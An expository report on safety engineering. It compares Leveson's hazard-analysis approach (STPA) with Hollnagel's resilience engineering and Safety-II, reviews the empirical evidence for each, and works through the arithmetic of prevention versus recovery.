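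Even with a perfect list of hazards, the calculation may be too big to carry out. The usual way to solve a Hamilton-Jacobi problem is to divide each quantity in the model into small intervals and calculate a value for every combination. A model with only position and speed, each divided into 100 intervals, has 10,000 combinations. A small drone needs about 12 quantities to describe its position, its tilt and how fast each is changing, which gives 10²⁴ combinations, more than any computer can work through.

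Engineers can simplify the model, but then the proof applies only to the simpler machine. They can also verify a smaller safe set, which restricts the machine more than necessary. Researchers increasingly train neural networks to approximate the safe set. Park and Tu report that the accuracy of these networks depends heavily on which states they are trained on. An approximation that is wrong near the boundary can label a state as safe when the machine can no longer avoid the hazard, so engineers need a further check before they can treat the result as a guarantee.

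Invariants can avoid much of this, since an engineer may prove something about billions of states with a single statement. Someone still has to find the right invariant, and a large program or neural network may not have one that people can check.

### Restrictions that stop useful work

Proving that a system will never enter a hazardous state does not prove that it will do its job. Computer scientists call these two properties safety and liveness. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. Ames and colleagues credit Leslie Lamport with introducing the idea of safety for computer programs in 1977. A radiation machine whose beam never turns on satisfies every safety rule in the simplified example, but it treats no patients.

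Caution makes a vehicle less useful well before that extreme. If the designers allowed for ice, on which the vehicle might brake at only 1 m/s², a controller travelling at 20 m/s would have to react 210 metres from an obstacle, so the vehicle would hardly ever reach that speed in city traffic. A better design would estimate how slippery the road is and slow down only when necessary, but then the proof would depend on the estimate.

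How cautious a system can be depends on the consequences of an unnecessary intervention. Hobbs and colleagues compare the F-16 with a lift. Designers can make a lift's door sensor very sensitive because passengers can usually take the stairs if a false alarm keeps the doors open. A fighter pilot on a mission has no similar alternative when a system intervenes unnecessarily.

### When stopping is dangerous

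Many interlocks stop the system when something goes wrong. A Therac-25 with its beam off harms nobody, and a train standing at a red signal is usually safe. But a patient may die if a ventilator stops, and an aeroplane can't safely stop in flight. It can circle, but only while it has fuel, so the model has to include the fuel and the distance to a runway.

It is even harder to design a nuclear reactor that cannot enter a hazardous state. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive decay continues to produce heat, which Kletz puts at about 6 percent of full power. If nothing carries that heat away, the core may melt. Most water-cooled reactors depend on pumps to remove the heat, which is why they have so many emergency cooling systems.

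Better design can make the stopped state safer. Hot water rises, so in a suitable layout it can circulate through a reactor without pumps. This failed at Three Mile Island because the core was only a little lower than the steam generators meant to cool the water, and loops in the pipes filled with steam and blocked the flow. Kletz describes newer designs in which natural circulation can carry away 25 percent of full power, about four times what is needed after a shutdown. The pumps can then fail without the core overheating, as long as the reactor has not also lost its water.

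## Why do Leveson and the resilience engineers disagree?

Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about how much of a system can be made safe by design, and about what to do with the rest. Neither would object to a reactor that can cool itself without pumps. Hollnagel's *From protection to resilience* (2008) calls safety by design "not only an option but a requirement" for the technical parts of a system.

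In a 2020 critique of more than 100 pages, Leveson called Safety-II "a giant step backward" and warned that it would probably lead to unnecessary accidents. She was responding to two books by Hollnagel, from 2014 and 2018, and deliberately left out what other people had written about Safety-II. Her arguments therefore apply less directly to Woods's theory of brittleness and spare capacity.

### Is Safety-I a fair description?

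Safety-I is Hollnagel's name for what he considers the usual approach to safety. Leveson calls it a straw man and says that in 40 years she has not come across an industry that works this way. She quotes a passage in which Hollnagel wrote that the usual practice of accident analysis and risk assessment implies a belief that designers can foresee everything that can go wrong. She says she has never met an engineer who believes this, and that one who did would put the risk at zero and have no reason to assess it.

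Hollnagel had made a similar claim more carefully in 2008. He described a "Theory W", in which designers foresee every contingency, procedures are complete and operators behave as trained. In the opposing "Theory Z", people keep a system safe by noticing its flaws and adjusting to them. He called both theories "idealised positions", so he wasn't claiming that any engineer fully believed the first. He also credited established practice with eliminating hazards by design, preventing the events that start accidents and installing barriers against harm. But he concluded that safety management had been "mainly reactive", because past events had driven it.

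"Reactive" is a poor word for this. A company that installs a barrier before anybody is hurt is acting in advance, even if an old accident gave it the idea. Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, favour Safety-II, yet even they begin their account of Safety-I with hazard analysis. One of Leveson's counterexamples is SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to keep submarines from flooding. Before 1963, the United States lost a submarine in peacetime every two or three years. By 2020, it had lost none that was in the programme, so the staff had no such losses to investigate and worked mainly on audits, certification and training. (The Navy did create SUBSAFE in reaction to an accident, the loss of the USS *Thresher*.)

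Hollnagel has better evidence for his claim that safety managers rely heavily on compliance. Provan and colleagues cite a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. In every country, most checked whether people followed procedures, audited workers' behaviour and investigated accidents. Most also assessed risks in advance.

Leveson accepts much of this for workplace safety, which deals with injuries such as falls from ladders. She says Hollnagel describes that field well, and she agrees that companies too often blame workers for not following procedures. In her account, workplace safety and the engineering of safe products separated around the 1930s. H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, had claimed that people caused far more accidents than unsafe conditions did, and opponents of engineering solutions used his claim to direct attention away from dangerous machines.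 She objects that Hollnagel describes workplace safety and then attributes its faults to the people who design aircraft.

Leveson also concedes to Hollnagel that most engineers explain accidents as chains of failures, and she has long criticised them for it. Safety-I is therefore a reasonable description of many workplaces and of a common way to explain accidents, but a bad description of how engineers make a submarine safe.

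### When more goes right and more goes wrong

Hollnagel wrote in 2014 that it is more important "that things go right than that things do not go wrong". Leveson applies this to a hypothetical chemical plant. If things go right when the plant meets its daily quota and go wrong when it releases toxic chemicals, Hollnagel's claim implies that meeting the quota matters more than preventing a release. Output and pollution can also rise together. If "going right" instead means that there is no accident, both sides of Hollnagel's comparison mean the same thing.

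Hollnagel could fairly reply that nothing has gone right on a day with a toxic release. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), another critique of Safety-II, quotes him defining it by the number of "intended and acceptable outcomes". Under this reading, a plant that makes 100 batches a year and has releases during two of them has 98 successes. If it prevents one release, it has 99, so more going right means less going wrong.

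The arithmetic works only if the number of batches stays the same. If the plant expands to 200 batches and has gas releases during four of them, its successes double from 98 to 196, but so do its releases. Managers could use the percentage of successes instead, but that gives a small spill the same weight as an explosion. They might also count a batch as a success if gas escaped but happened to harm nobody. To avoid these mistakes, somebody has to list the losses and hazardous states that matter, which is Leveson's first step.

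The charitable reading answers Leveson's example, but it makes Safety-II depend on a list of hazards. It also leaves Hollnagel with a useful claim about methods, that managers who improve the conditions of everyday work will get fewer accidents and more output. Leveson has no reason to reject this, but she objects to his claim that focusing on preventing accidents makes safety compete with productivity. She cites an early American study, covering more than 50 billion hours of work, which found that production rose with safety. The study does not show whether one caused the other, since a well-run factory may do better at both.

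### Learning from uneventful days

Leveson imagines that her husband always fills the car's tank before he comes home. All she learns from this is that she doesn't need to check the fuel gauge, so she never does. One day he doesn't fill the tank, and she is stranded.

Leveson argues that most major accidents result from this kind of overconfidence. People often discover the limits of safe operation only by crossing them, and crossing them does not always cause an accident. If a nurse skips a step to save time and no patient suffers, the nurse may conclude that the step is unnecessary. In her later paper on healthcare, Leveson calls learning from success "quite weak" compared with learning from failure or from a well-designed experiment.

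A simple calculation supports her. Suppose that skipping the step causes an accident in one shift out of 1,000. A nurse who skips it on 100 shifts has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of having no accident, and so learns almost nothing about the danger from 100 shifts without one.

But Hollnagel asks managers to study how people do the work, not to count uneventful shifts, and somebody who watches a single shift may see the nurse skip the step. Leveson's argument is a good reason not to infer from an absence of injuries that a practice is safe, but it is a much weaker reason not to watch how people work.

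One of Leveson's hospital cases shows what an observer might miss. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and those patients had been fine, but this operation was new and required it, and nobody had told the nurse. The usual conversation between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, and the electronic record did not specify who should give it, so everyone thought somebody else was giving it. The same thing happened three times before investigators using Leveson's methods worked out why.

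Someone watching staff prepare for the older operations would have found nothing wrong. Someone watching the new operation might have noticed that nobody gave the drug, but only if they knew the patient needed it. An analyst who started from the hazard, a patient going into surgery without a necessary drug, would have asked at once whose job it was to give the drug.

Observation, for its part, can show whether people take the precautions that hazard analysis identifies. In another of her examples, Leveson says that an engineer can know that a crew must close a certain valve after maintenance without studying how the crew does all its other work. She is right, but the engineer may not know that the crew changes shift halfway through the job and sometimes leaves the valve open.

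The two sides also disagree about incident reports. Hollnagel argued in 2014 that organisations would have less need for large databases of reports if they described everyday work and its expected variation. Leveson doubts that anyone could describe all the variation, because she has investigated accidents in which nobody understood the operators' actions until afterwards. She defends the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. Its analysts look for patterns in the reports, and their work has led to changes in cockpit design. Many of the reports describe flights that ended well although something went wrong, so evidence that is useful to both sides is hard to classify as "success" or "failure".

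### How much can designers foresee?

Hollnagel uses "safety by design" for precautions that people take ahead of time, and "safety by management" for keeping the system's variability within acceptable limits while it runs. He argues that the first is never enough because many systems are "intractable". To be tractable, a system must meet four conditions:

- People know the principles by which it works.
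- They can describe it without too many details.
- They can finish the description fairly quickly.
- The system does not change while they are describing it.

In his 2014 book, he gave a suburban railway as an example of a tractable system and emergency management after a natural disaster as an example of an intractable one. People can't fully describe an intractable system, so they can't write complete instructions for it.

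Leveson replies that engineers have never claimed complete foresight and routinely talk about "unknown unknowns". She denies that designed machines are intractable, since nobody could build an aircraft that changed faster than its engineers could describe it. Even a disaster response depends on supplies, radios and trained people arranged beforehand. She says that if engineers cannot understand a dangerous system they designed, the last thing she would want is to ask a human to operate it. This is a strong argument against putting such a system into service, but it is less help to the people who already have to run one.

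Much of this disagreement is about the word "design". Hollnagel writes that nobody can design an organisation as they would a machine, because people vary. Leveson uses the word to cover procedures, management structures, incentives and the feedback that managers use while the system runs. Hollnagel also calls safety management "a kind of control". If a manager sees that a ward is short of nurses and stops admitting patients, Hollnagel can call this safety by management and Leveson can call it enforcing a safety constraint.

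They also define "hazard" differently. To Hollnagel, it is an event that can lead to a known loss, whereas to Leveson it is a state. Countless events, such as a power cut, a faded label or a distracting phone call, might lead somebody to join the wrong hospital tubes, but a connector that does not fit prevents the wrong connection in every case. Hollnagel says that designers can eliminate hazards only if events develop predictably. This is too strong if hazards are states, though designers must still anticipate the state.

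Leveson and the resilience engineers still have a factual disagreement about how often engineers can predict behaviour that emerges from the interaction of many parts. In an appendix to her critique, Leveson writes that for engineered systems "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior". Elsewhere in the paper, she says that engineers now build systems whose unintended behaviour they cannot anticipate or guard against. She may mean that nobody can test every state of such a system, but that a good hazard analysis can still find most of the dangerous interactions. However, she gives no figures to show that prediction is usually possible.

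One of Leveson's examples shows why the question is hard to settle. In 1993, an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a storm, and its software blocked reverse thrust because it treated the aircraft as still in the air. The aircraft ran off the runway and hit a mound. Leveson says engineers could in theory have found this design error during development. Nineteen years later, the Tupolev in Moscow crashed for nearly the same reason. The danger was known by then, so the second accident supports her view that such interactions are predictable. But nobody had removed the danger from the Tupolev, so the accident also supports Hollnagel's view that safety by design will be incomplete in practice.

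### Relying on people to adapt

A resilience engineer might see the emergency department's private stashes of medicine as a strength. Leveson would be more likely to ask why a computer fault could lock staff out of the drug cabinets.

Leveson accepts that systems need people to adapt, but she objects to relying on adaptation without designing for it. She writes that engineers keep people in systems because people can vary what they do, and that if a procedure could cover every situation, engineers would automate the job. But people can't adapt to everything. In her example, hospitals have backup generators because it would be unrealistic to expect staff to adapt without electricity. She also fears that investigators will blame operators for not being resilient enough, much as they used to blame them for human error. Hollnagel does not intend this, but a company that wanted to avoid paying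 for a redesign could easily use his ideas that way.

People also adapt in ways that make a system less safe. Leveson reports that doctors and nurses under pressure to treat more outpatients often waive safety controls, such as the pause to check details before a procedure. This is the ordinary adjustment to limited time that Hollnagel describes. His remedy is to monitor such variation and "dampen" it when it threatens to get out of control. Leveson says this is easy to recommend but very hard to do, because somebody has to know at the time which variations are dangerous. Designers need human operators because they do not always know this themselves.

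Designers sometimes do know that a particular kind of variation is dangerous, and that can be enough to guard against it. In another of Leveson's examples, an electronic prescribing system detects what looks like a lethal dose and asks the doctor to confirm it, leaving the decision to the doctor.

Hollnagel's objection to constraints is harder to defend. He wrote in 2014 that constraining people's performance cannot prevent failures, because it would also affect the outcomes that people want. Leveson's counterexample is the locked cockpit door, which keeps attackers out. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, but Leveson considers such cases much less likely than attacks from the cabin. Hollnagel is right that constraints have harmful side effects, but this does not show that they cannot prevent failures.

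Relying on adaptation is dangerous but unavoidable, so designers should reduce the need for it and equip people to do it well. Whether a particular adaptation shows a strength or a design fault depends largely on what the designers knew. The first time the drug cabinets froze, the staff improvised to make up for a gap that perhaps nobody had foreseen. If the cabinets froze every month and the hospital left the nurses to cope, that would be a design fault.

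### A critic from workplace safety

Cooper writes about occupational safety, the field that Leveson thinks Hollnagel described well. He groups Safety-II with two related movements, Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance, and calls them all "New View". He argues that their main ideas are untested and that no peer-reviewed study had shown whether they reduce injuries, although regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had already taken them up. This criticism is serious because companies were acting on the advice, but Provan and colleagues also report no compelling evidence that safety professionals, who mostly work in the traditional way, improve safety.

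Cooper's other criticisms are weaker. He says New View has no practical methods of its own, but describes FRAM in the same paper. He also says resilience engineers repeatedly test the limits of a system until it fails and then have to add more controls, which creates the bureaucracy they complain about. Woods recommends nearly the opposite, which is to keep capacity in reserve. Like Hollnagel, Cooper is partly arguing against a position his opponents do not hold.

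Cooper shows that even Hollnagel's account of workplace safety is open to dispute. Supporters of Safety-II often present workers as the solution and accuse traditional managers of treating them as the problem. Cooper finds both views of workers in traditional workplace safety, and cites American and British safety law as evidence that employers were supposed to involve workers long before Safety-II.

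### Combining control and adaptation

Provan and colleagues, who include Woods, say that many safety managers are confused by theories that seem to contradict one another and their own companies' practices. They describe two ways to manage safety. In "centralized control", managers decide what is safe and use rules, roles and audits to make the work conform. In "guided adaptability", managers help people adjust to surprises, give them the resources to coordinate, and advise them on when to sacrifice one goal for another.

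The idea that organisations need both is old. Provan and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Katz, who wrote in the 1960s that an organisation needs people to perform their roles dependably and also to act on their own initiative when something unplanned happens. Their own proposal is less balanced. They think most safety professionals already practise centralised control, and they want to move them towards guided adaptability. They define the basic duty of these professionals as noticing how risks are changing and getting somebody to act "before people are harmed", a definition Leveson could accept unchanged.

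It is harder to decide when to insist on the rules and when to let people depart from them. Leveson's distinction between constraints and procedures helps, because managers can insist on the constraints and let people vary the procedures. This works less well when constraints conflict, as they did in the emergency department in "free fall".

### Different systems in mind

Some of the dispute comes from the industries each author knows best. Leveson has worked mostly in aerospace and defence, where engineers choose the parts of a system and can analyse it before anyone uses it. She suspects that healthcare influenced Hollnagel's view of safety, partly because he often writes of "adverse outcomes", a term she has seen only in that field. A hospital cannot choose its patients or specify how their bodies work. Its hazards also conflict more often, because a patient may die from a risky treatment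 or from going without it.

Leveson recognises these differences but still thinks hospitals should adopt her approach, because people design their equipment, records and procedures. She considers systems theory best for things that people design, and complexity theory better for things whose behaviour people can only study as it arises, such as the weather and some communities. An emergency department includes both kinds. Engineers can analyse its drug cabinets in advance, but not the exact mix of patients who will arrive on a particular evening.

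If Leveson and the resilience engineers agreed on the meanings of "design", "hazard" and "going right", and said which kind of system they had in mind, much of their argument would disappear. They would still disagree about how many dangerous interactions analysts can find before a system enters service, and about whether people who study everyday work find dangers that hazard analysts miss. Researchers could test both questions by having separate teams apply the two approaches to the same new system, then comparing each team's findings with what later went wrong.

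## What evidence is there that either approach makes systems safer?

Several researchers have had people apply different hazard analysis methods to the same system. They usually counted the hazards each method found on paper, and most did not track what later went wrong. A longer list of hazards makes a system safer only if engineers or managers change something because of it and those changes reduce losses. For both schools, there is less evidence that the analysis leads to changes than that it finds hazards, and less still that the changes reduce losses.

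### STPA against older methods

Engineers have used two older methods for decades. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Thomas reproduces an early example in which a hot water tank bursts if its relief valve sticks and another fault keeps the gas flowing. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with each part, ask how it could fail and work out how that would affect the whole system.

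*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared both with STPA, Leveson's method of searching for unsafe commands. Twenty-one students at the University of Stuttgart worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Each group then agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

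| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, and extra time does not fully explain them. With STPA, the students took 23% longer than with FMEA but listed about 36% more requirements. They found the three methods about equally easy to use.

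However, the three shares of requirements add up to exactly 100%. That could happen only if no two groups found the same requirement, or if Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a shared requirement once for each group that found it. Double counting is much more likely, so the figures show which method produced the longest lists, not what fraction of the known requirements each one found. The scores also don't reflect how important each requirement was. The experiment produced only nine lists, three for each method, all written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

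Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, also looked at which hazards each method found. One researcher had already applied STPA to a car system that detects obstacles, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does nothing. A second researcher, who had not reviewed those results, applied FMEA to the same system. The two analyses took about the same time and produced 22 and 21 hazards. (Many of these, such as a missing brake signal, are what Leveson would call causes of a hazard.)

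Half of the STPA hazards had no match in the FMEA list, including several in which the car brakes when it does not need to. The FMEA list had eight hazards that the STPA list lacked, among them a failure to return the brakes to manual control and an attacker posing as a measuring device. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods deliver similar results. The lists were similar in length but quite different in content, so a manufacturer would find more hazards by using both methods than by using either alone.

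The study by Sulaman and colleagues also weakens the claim that older methods cannot deal with software, because software was involved in similar shares of the hazards found only by FMEA and only by STPA. However, STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals. Sulaman and colleagues wanted an independent test because STPA's own developers had made or helped with the earlier comparisons. In one of these, Fleming and colleagues found 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official analyses of a new procedure for changing altitude over the ocean.

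### No complete list to score against

Researchers can't calculate what fraction of the hazards a method finds, because nobody has a complete list of hazards for a real system. Thomas points out that fault tree analysis has no rule for when to stop, and that many finished trees omit important events. One tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system had no branch for an air traffic controller who doesn't notice an alert on the screen.

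The overlap between two hazard lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Sulaman and colleagues ended up with 30 different hazards. STPA found 22 and FMEA found 19 (after merging entries that matched the same STPA hazard), with 11 on both lists. FMEA therefore found half of STPA's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, there would be 38 in total, and both analysts would have missed eight. The real total is probably higher, because analysts tend to notice the same obvious dangers, which makes the overlap larger.

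*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods, including STPA and Hollnagel's FRAM, by scoring each analysis against a benchmark. Four analysts each applied one method to the same hypothetical job. STPA matched the benchmark best overall, with the highest rate of hits and the second-lowest rate of false alarms.

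This study directly compares a method from each school, but it is small. Each analyst used only one method, so STPA may have scored higher because the best analyst used it. FRAM may also have been at a disadvantage because it is meant to trace how ordinary variations combine, while the test rewarded a list of risks. Such a test also counts any risk that is not in the benchmark as a "false alarm", so finding a real danger that the benchmark omits lowers an analyst's score.

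Analysts who repeat their own analysis may not get the same results. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested how consistent analysts' results were when they repeated an analysis, and how well those results matched a reference. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods tested had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues later compared CAST, Leveson's method for investigating accidents, with two alternatives and found no meaningful difference in how consistently analysts repeated their own work.

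Groups may analyse hazards better than individuals. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that a related method was highly valid when they pooled several people's analyses. One person's STPA is therefore likely to have gaps, even if that person has followed every step.

### Trials by regulators

Aviation specialists have tested STPA against events in real systems, which is a better standard than a benchmark. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project with staff from American, European and Brazilian regulators, NASA and the United Nations' aviation agency. The participants learned STPA and applied it to systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. They then saw a record of problems found in service,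 which neither they nor the original teams had known about. According to the report, the participants had found real flaws that the original teams had missed.

The result is promising, but none of the report's eleven key findings includes a number, and all of them rest on the participants' own judgements. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook for the method. Whatever method it uses, a new team that examines a finished design will often find something the designers missed. A fairer test would have another new team examine the same design using the older methods.

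Most participants also believed that STPA would catch the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. Two of these aircraft had crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after their software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The participants already knew about the crashes, so their opinion is weaker evidence than flaws they found without knowing the outcome.

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports a similar exercise with 59 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They too found flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But they worried that a company might leave out a backup of a different design by arguing that STPA had already identified every significant hazard. The commission had no specific criteria for judging such an analysis or the competence of the people who did it. This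 is a good reason to use STPA in addition to backups, not instead of them.

There is less evidence that STPA changes what companies build. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the European regulator has used it on aviation projects and in writing rules, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration has covered it in internal training for six years. This shows that regulators take the method seriously, but not that it has changed aircraft. The participants also pointed out that a manufacturer that finds new dangers with a better method may face more questions and a longer certification, so it has little reason to tell the regulator.

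### Studies of resilience

Resilience engineers have many descriptions of people coping with trouble, but much less evidence about how to help them cope better. In *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety*, Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015) reviewed 61 journal articles and classed 20 as conceptual and 41, including case studies, as empirical. A case study like the one of the emergency department in "free fall" can show how staff regained control, but without a comparison it cannot establish which of their actions helped, or whether another department would benefit from copying them.

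Bergström and colleagues also found that the articles typically expected individuals, either front-line staff or managers, to do the adapting. This gives some support to Leveson's fear that investigators will blame operators for not being resilient enough.

Ten years later, Herrera and colleagues, who work in the field, still found that most research relied on case studies. They called for "more solid empirical evidence" that the measures recommended to managers improve everyday work. They also pointed out that resilience engineers advocate looking ahead but mostly study past events. In shipping, much of the work remains conceptual.

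Health care has gone further, partly because large research projects have turned the theory into practical tools. These include the Resilience Learning Tool and the Resilience Toolkit, which help staff discuss how they work and why their work usually succeeds. Herrera and colleagues cite studies in Norway and Sweden in which the tools were popular and gave staff a chance to reflect on their practice, but do not report whether patients came to less harm. Popularity is weak evidence even of a change in practice, because staff can value a discussion without changing how they work.

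Projects that use Woods's theory of graceful extensibility may be closer to showing such a change. Herrera and colleagues say that work in software engineering and railways is beginning to produce strategies that improve adaptive capacity. Researchers would need a sound way to measure that capacity to judge how much it improves.

The main attempt to measure resilience is the Resilience Analysis Grid, the set of questions about Hollnagel's four potentials. Researchers have adapted it for emergency departments, among other settings. A department might learn from it that nobody monitors how many beds are free, which would be useful even if the overall score were meaningless. To validate the score, researchers would have to score many departments and then check whether those with higher scores coped better with later surges. Herrera and colleagues write that resilience work in health care still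 needs validated frameworks, among other things. The questions also differ between industries, so researchers can't directly compare a hospital's score with a railway's.

### When automation hinders pilots

In a more detailed study from the resilience school, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to examine how automation affected flight crews during emergencies. They traced how mismatches developed between the crew, the automated systems and the actual situation, and how people resolved them. Woods (2025) summarises the study in a set of slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*.

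Rayo and colleagues set out to study both help and hindrance, but nearly all their main findings are about hindrance. Automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to fix a problem. One system could compensate for another's misbehaviour until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was even harder to recover from, as in the decompensation Woods had described earlier. Systems meant to catch failures could also fail. A missing alert delayed the crew's diagnosis, and a false one led them to take the wrong action.

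Connections between systems caused further problems. They could spread a fault that would otherwise have stayed in one place, or undermine a backup by making it depend on the same thing as the system it was meant to replace. Crews could not always tell which system had authority over what, and control sometimes passed late and abruptly between crew and automation. Crews played a central role in resolving these problems by reconfiguring the automation.

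These findings support particular design changes, such as clearer displays of which system has authority over what. They cannot show whether automation makes flying safer overall, because the researchers chose only incidents and accidents, leaving out flights on which an automated system corrected a fault and nobody had anything to report. Woods's summary also omits how many of the eighteen cases showed each problem. The study does not support one school over the other, since an analyst using STPA would describe many of the same problems as poor feedback or conflicting commands.

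### Aviation's falling accident rate

Leveson points to commercial aviation's falling accident rate as evidence that the engineering approach to safety works. Learmount, in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, counts 2,230 deaths in 41 fatal airline accidents in 1985, the worst year on record, and 420 deaths in 11 fatal accidents in 2025. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the Brittleness Problem*, reports that by 2019 accidents per million flights had fallen by 60%, while the number of flights had more than tripled.

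Airlines and manufacturers rely heavily on certification, strict procedures and accident investigation, and flying has become very safe. This is evidence that constraints and the study of failure can work.

Aviation's falling accident rate is much weaker evidence for STPA. Much of the improvement came before Leveson developed her accident model in the early 2000s, and manufacturers achieved it largely with fault trees and FMEA, which she considers inadequate for modern systems. Supporters of those methods could therefore cite the same record. Leveson could reply that past success is a poor guide because newer aircraft contain far more software. Mohrmann reports signs that the accident rate is levelling off, and blames a growing gap between crews and increasingly complex aircraft. But the rate may also be levelling off because the remaining accidents are the hardest to prevent.

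Too many things changed in aviation at once for anyone to credit the fall in accidents to a single method. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) discusses how technology reduced accidents, how accident rates differ between generations of aircraft, and how a positive safety culture grew. Pilots' ability to adapt probably contributed too, since a crew that recovers from a fault can prevent an accident. To isolate the effect of one method, researchers would need to compare groups of aircraft or airlines that differed mainly in that method. This is difficult because regulators require everyone to follow much the same rules.

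### Why evidence about losses is so scarce

None of these studies shows that STPA or a resilience programme reduced deaths, injuries or other losses. The missing evidence for STPA is a comparison of accident rates between similar systems designed with and without it. For resilience engineering, it is a comparison of harm, or of recovery from emergencies, between similar organisations that did and did not adopt its recommendations.

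The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is better evidence for prevention in general, though not for STPA, which was developed decades after the programme began. If losses had continued at the rate before 1963, the Navy would have lost roughly 20 to 30 submarines by 2020, but it lost none that were in the programme. Chance cannot plausibly explain this, although other improvements in submarines and training may explain part of it. Single measures, such as the protective circuits that the Therac-20 had and the Therac-25 lacked, are easier to assess than whole methods.

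Accidents are too rare for most companies to learn much by comparing their own accident rates. Suppose a type of chemical plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a new method would halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 4,700 years of plant operation with the method and another 4,700 without it. With 100 plants in each group, the study would take 47 years, and by then the plants and the method would both have changed.

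Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting hazardous states. If each plant enters one about once a year and the method halves that rate, 47 plants in each group would be enough for a one-year study. The same records could help test both schools, because good prevention should make hazardous states less frequent and good preparation for recovery should increase the share that end without a loss.

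But a method might prevent many minor releases and do nothing about the rare combination of events that destroys a plant. The count would also have to come from instruments or independent observers where possible. If it relied on voluntary reports, a plant whose workers trusted their managers enough to report every leak could look more dangerous than one whose workers kept quiet.

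## When is recovery enough, and when must the hazardous state be prevented?

Companies that count hazardous states can also use the count to choose between prevention and recovery. The expected number of losses is the number of times a system enters a hazardous state multiplied by the share of those entries that nobody reverses in time:

losses per year = entries per year × share not recovered

Suppose a chemical plant enters a hazardous state ten times a year and its operators fail to recover 1% of the time. The plant would average 0.1 losses a year, or one every ten years. If the company expands to a hundred such plants and both rates stay the same, it would average a thousand hazardous states and ten losses a year, or about one every five weeks, even though its operators are as good as before.

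| Entries per year | Share not recovered | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 |

The company would have to cut the unrecovered share to 0.01% to get back to one loss in ten years through recovery alone. Human operators are unlikely to manage that. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training might reduce this to one in a hundred. The 1% in the example is therefore already the best figure HSE would accept.

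Automatic equipment can do better, and engineers use a version of the same calculation to decide how much better it must be. HSE's laboratory, HSL (2016), explains that in layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often an accident would still happen despite the plant's protective layers and compare the result with a target. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes how to turn the remaining gap into a requirement for a safety system. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years and the target is one accident in 10,000 years, the system may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it has to act. Engineers also have to add up the accident rates from separate faults, because three faults that each just meet the target together produce three times the target rate.

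The calculation assumes the unrecovered share stays constant. That share will probably rise if hazardous states occur close together, because staff who are dealing with one have less capacity for the next. The calculation also leaves out how bad each loss is.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Netflix measures its reliability by how often viewers succeed when they try to watch something. At 99.99%, one attempt in 10,000 fails, and the viewer can usually try again. A company can accept thousands of such failures as long as they don't drive away too many customers.

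A large release of radiation is different because nobody can reverse it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) advises designers of new nuclear plants on the "practical elimination" of events that could lead to a large release, or to one that happens too early for people nearby to protect themselves. Designers may treat such an event as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if they can show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. The second option is weaker than proving that a state cannot be reached, but it requires much more than a good emergency plan.

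### Time to respond

Recovery can prevent a loss only if people or machines can detect the problem, decide what to do and do it in time. Engineers call the time available the process safety time. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the time between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did not act.

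Suppose a reactor vessel will burst ten minutes after its cooling fails. An alarm sounds after two minutes, the operator takes four minutes to work out what is wrong, and a valve takes one minute to open. That leaves three minutes to spare. But if several alarms sound at once and the diagnosis takes eight minutes, the valve opens a minute too late. The company therefore has to plan for the slowest likely response rather than the average.

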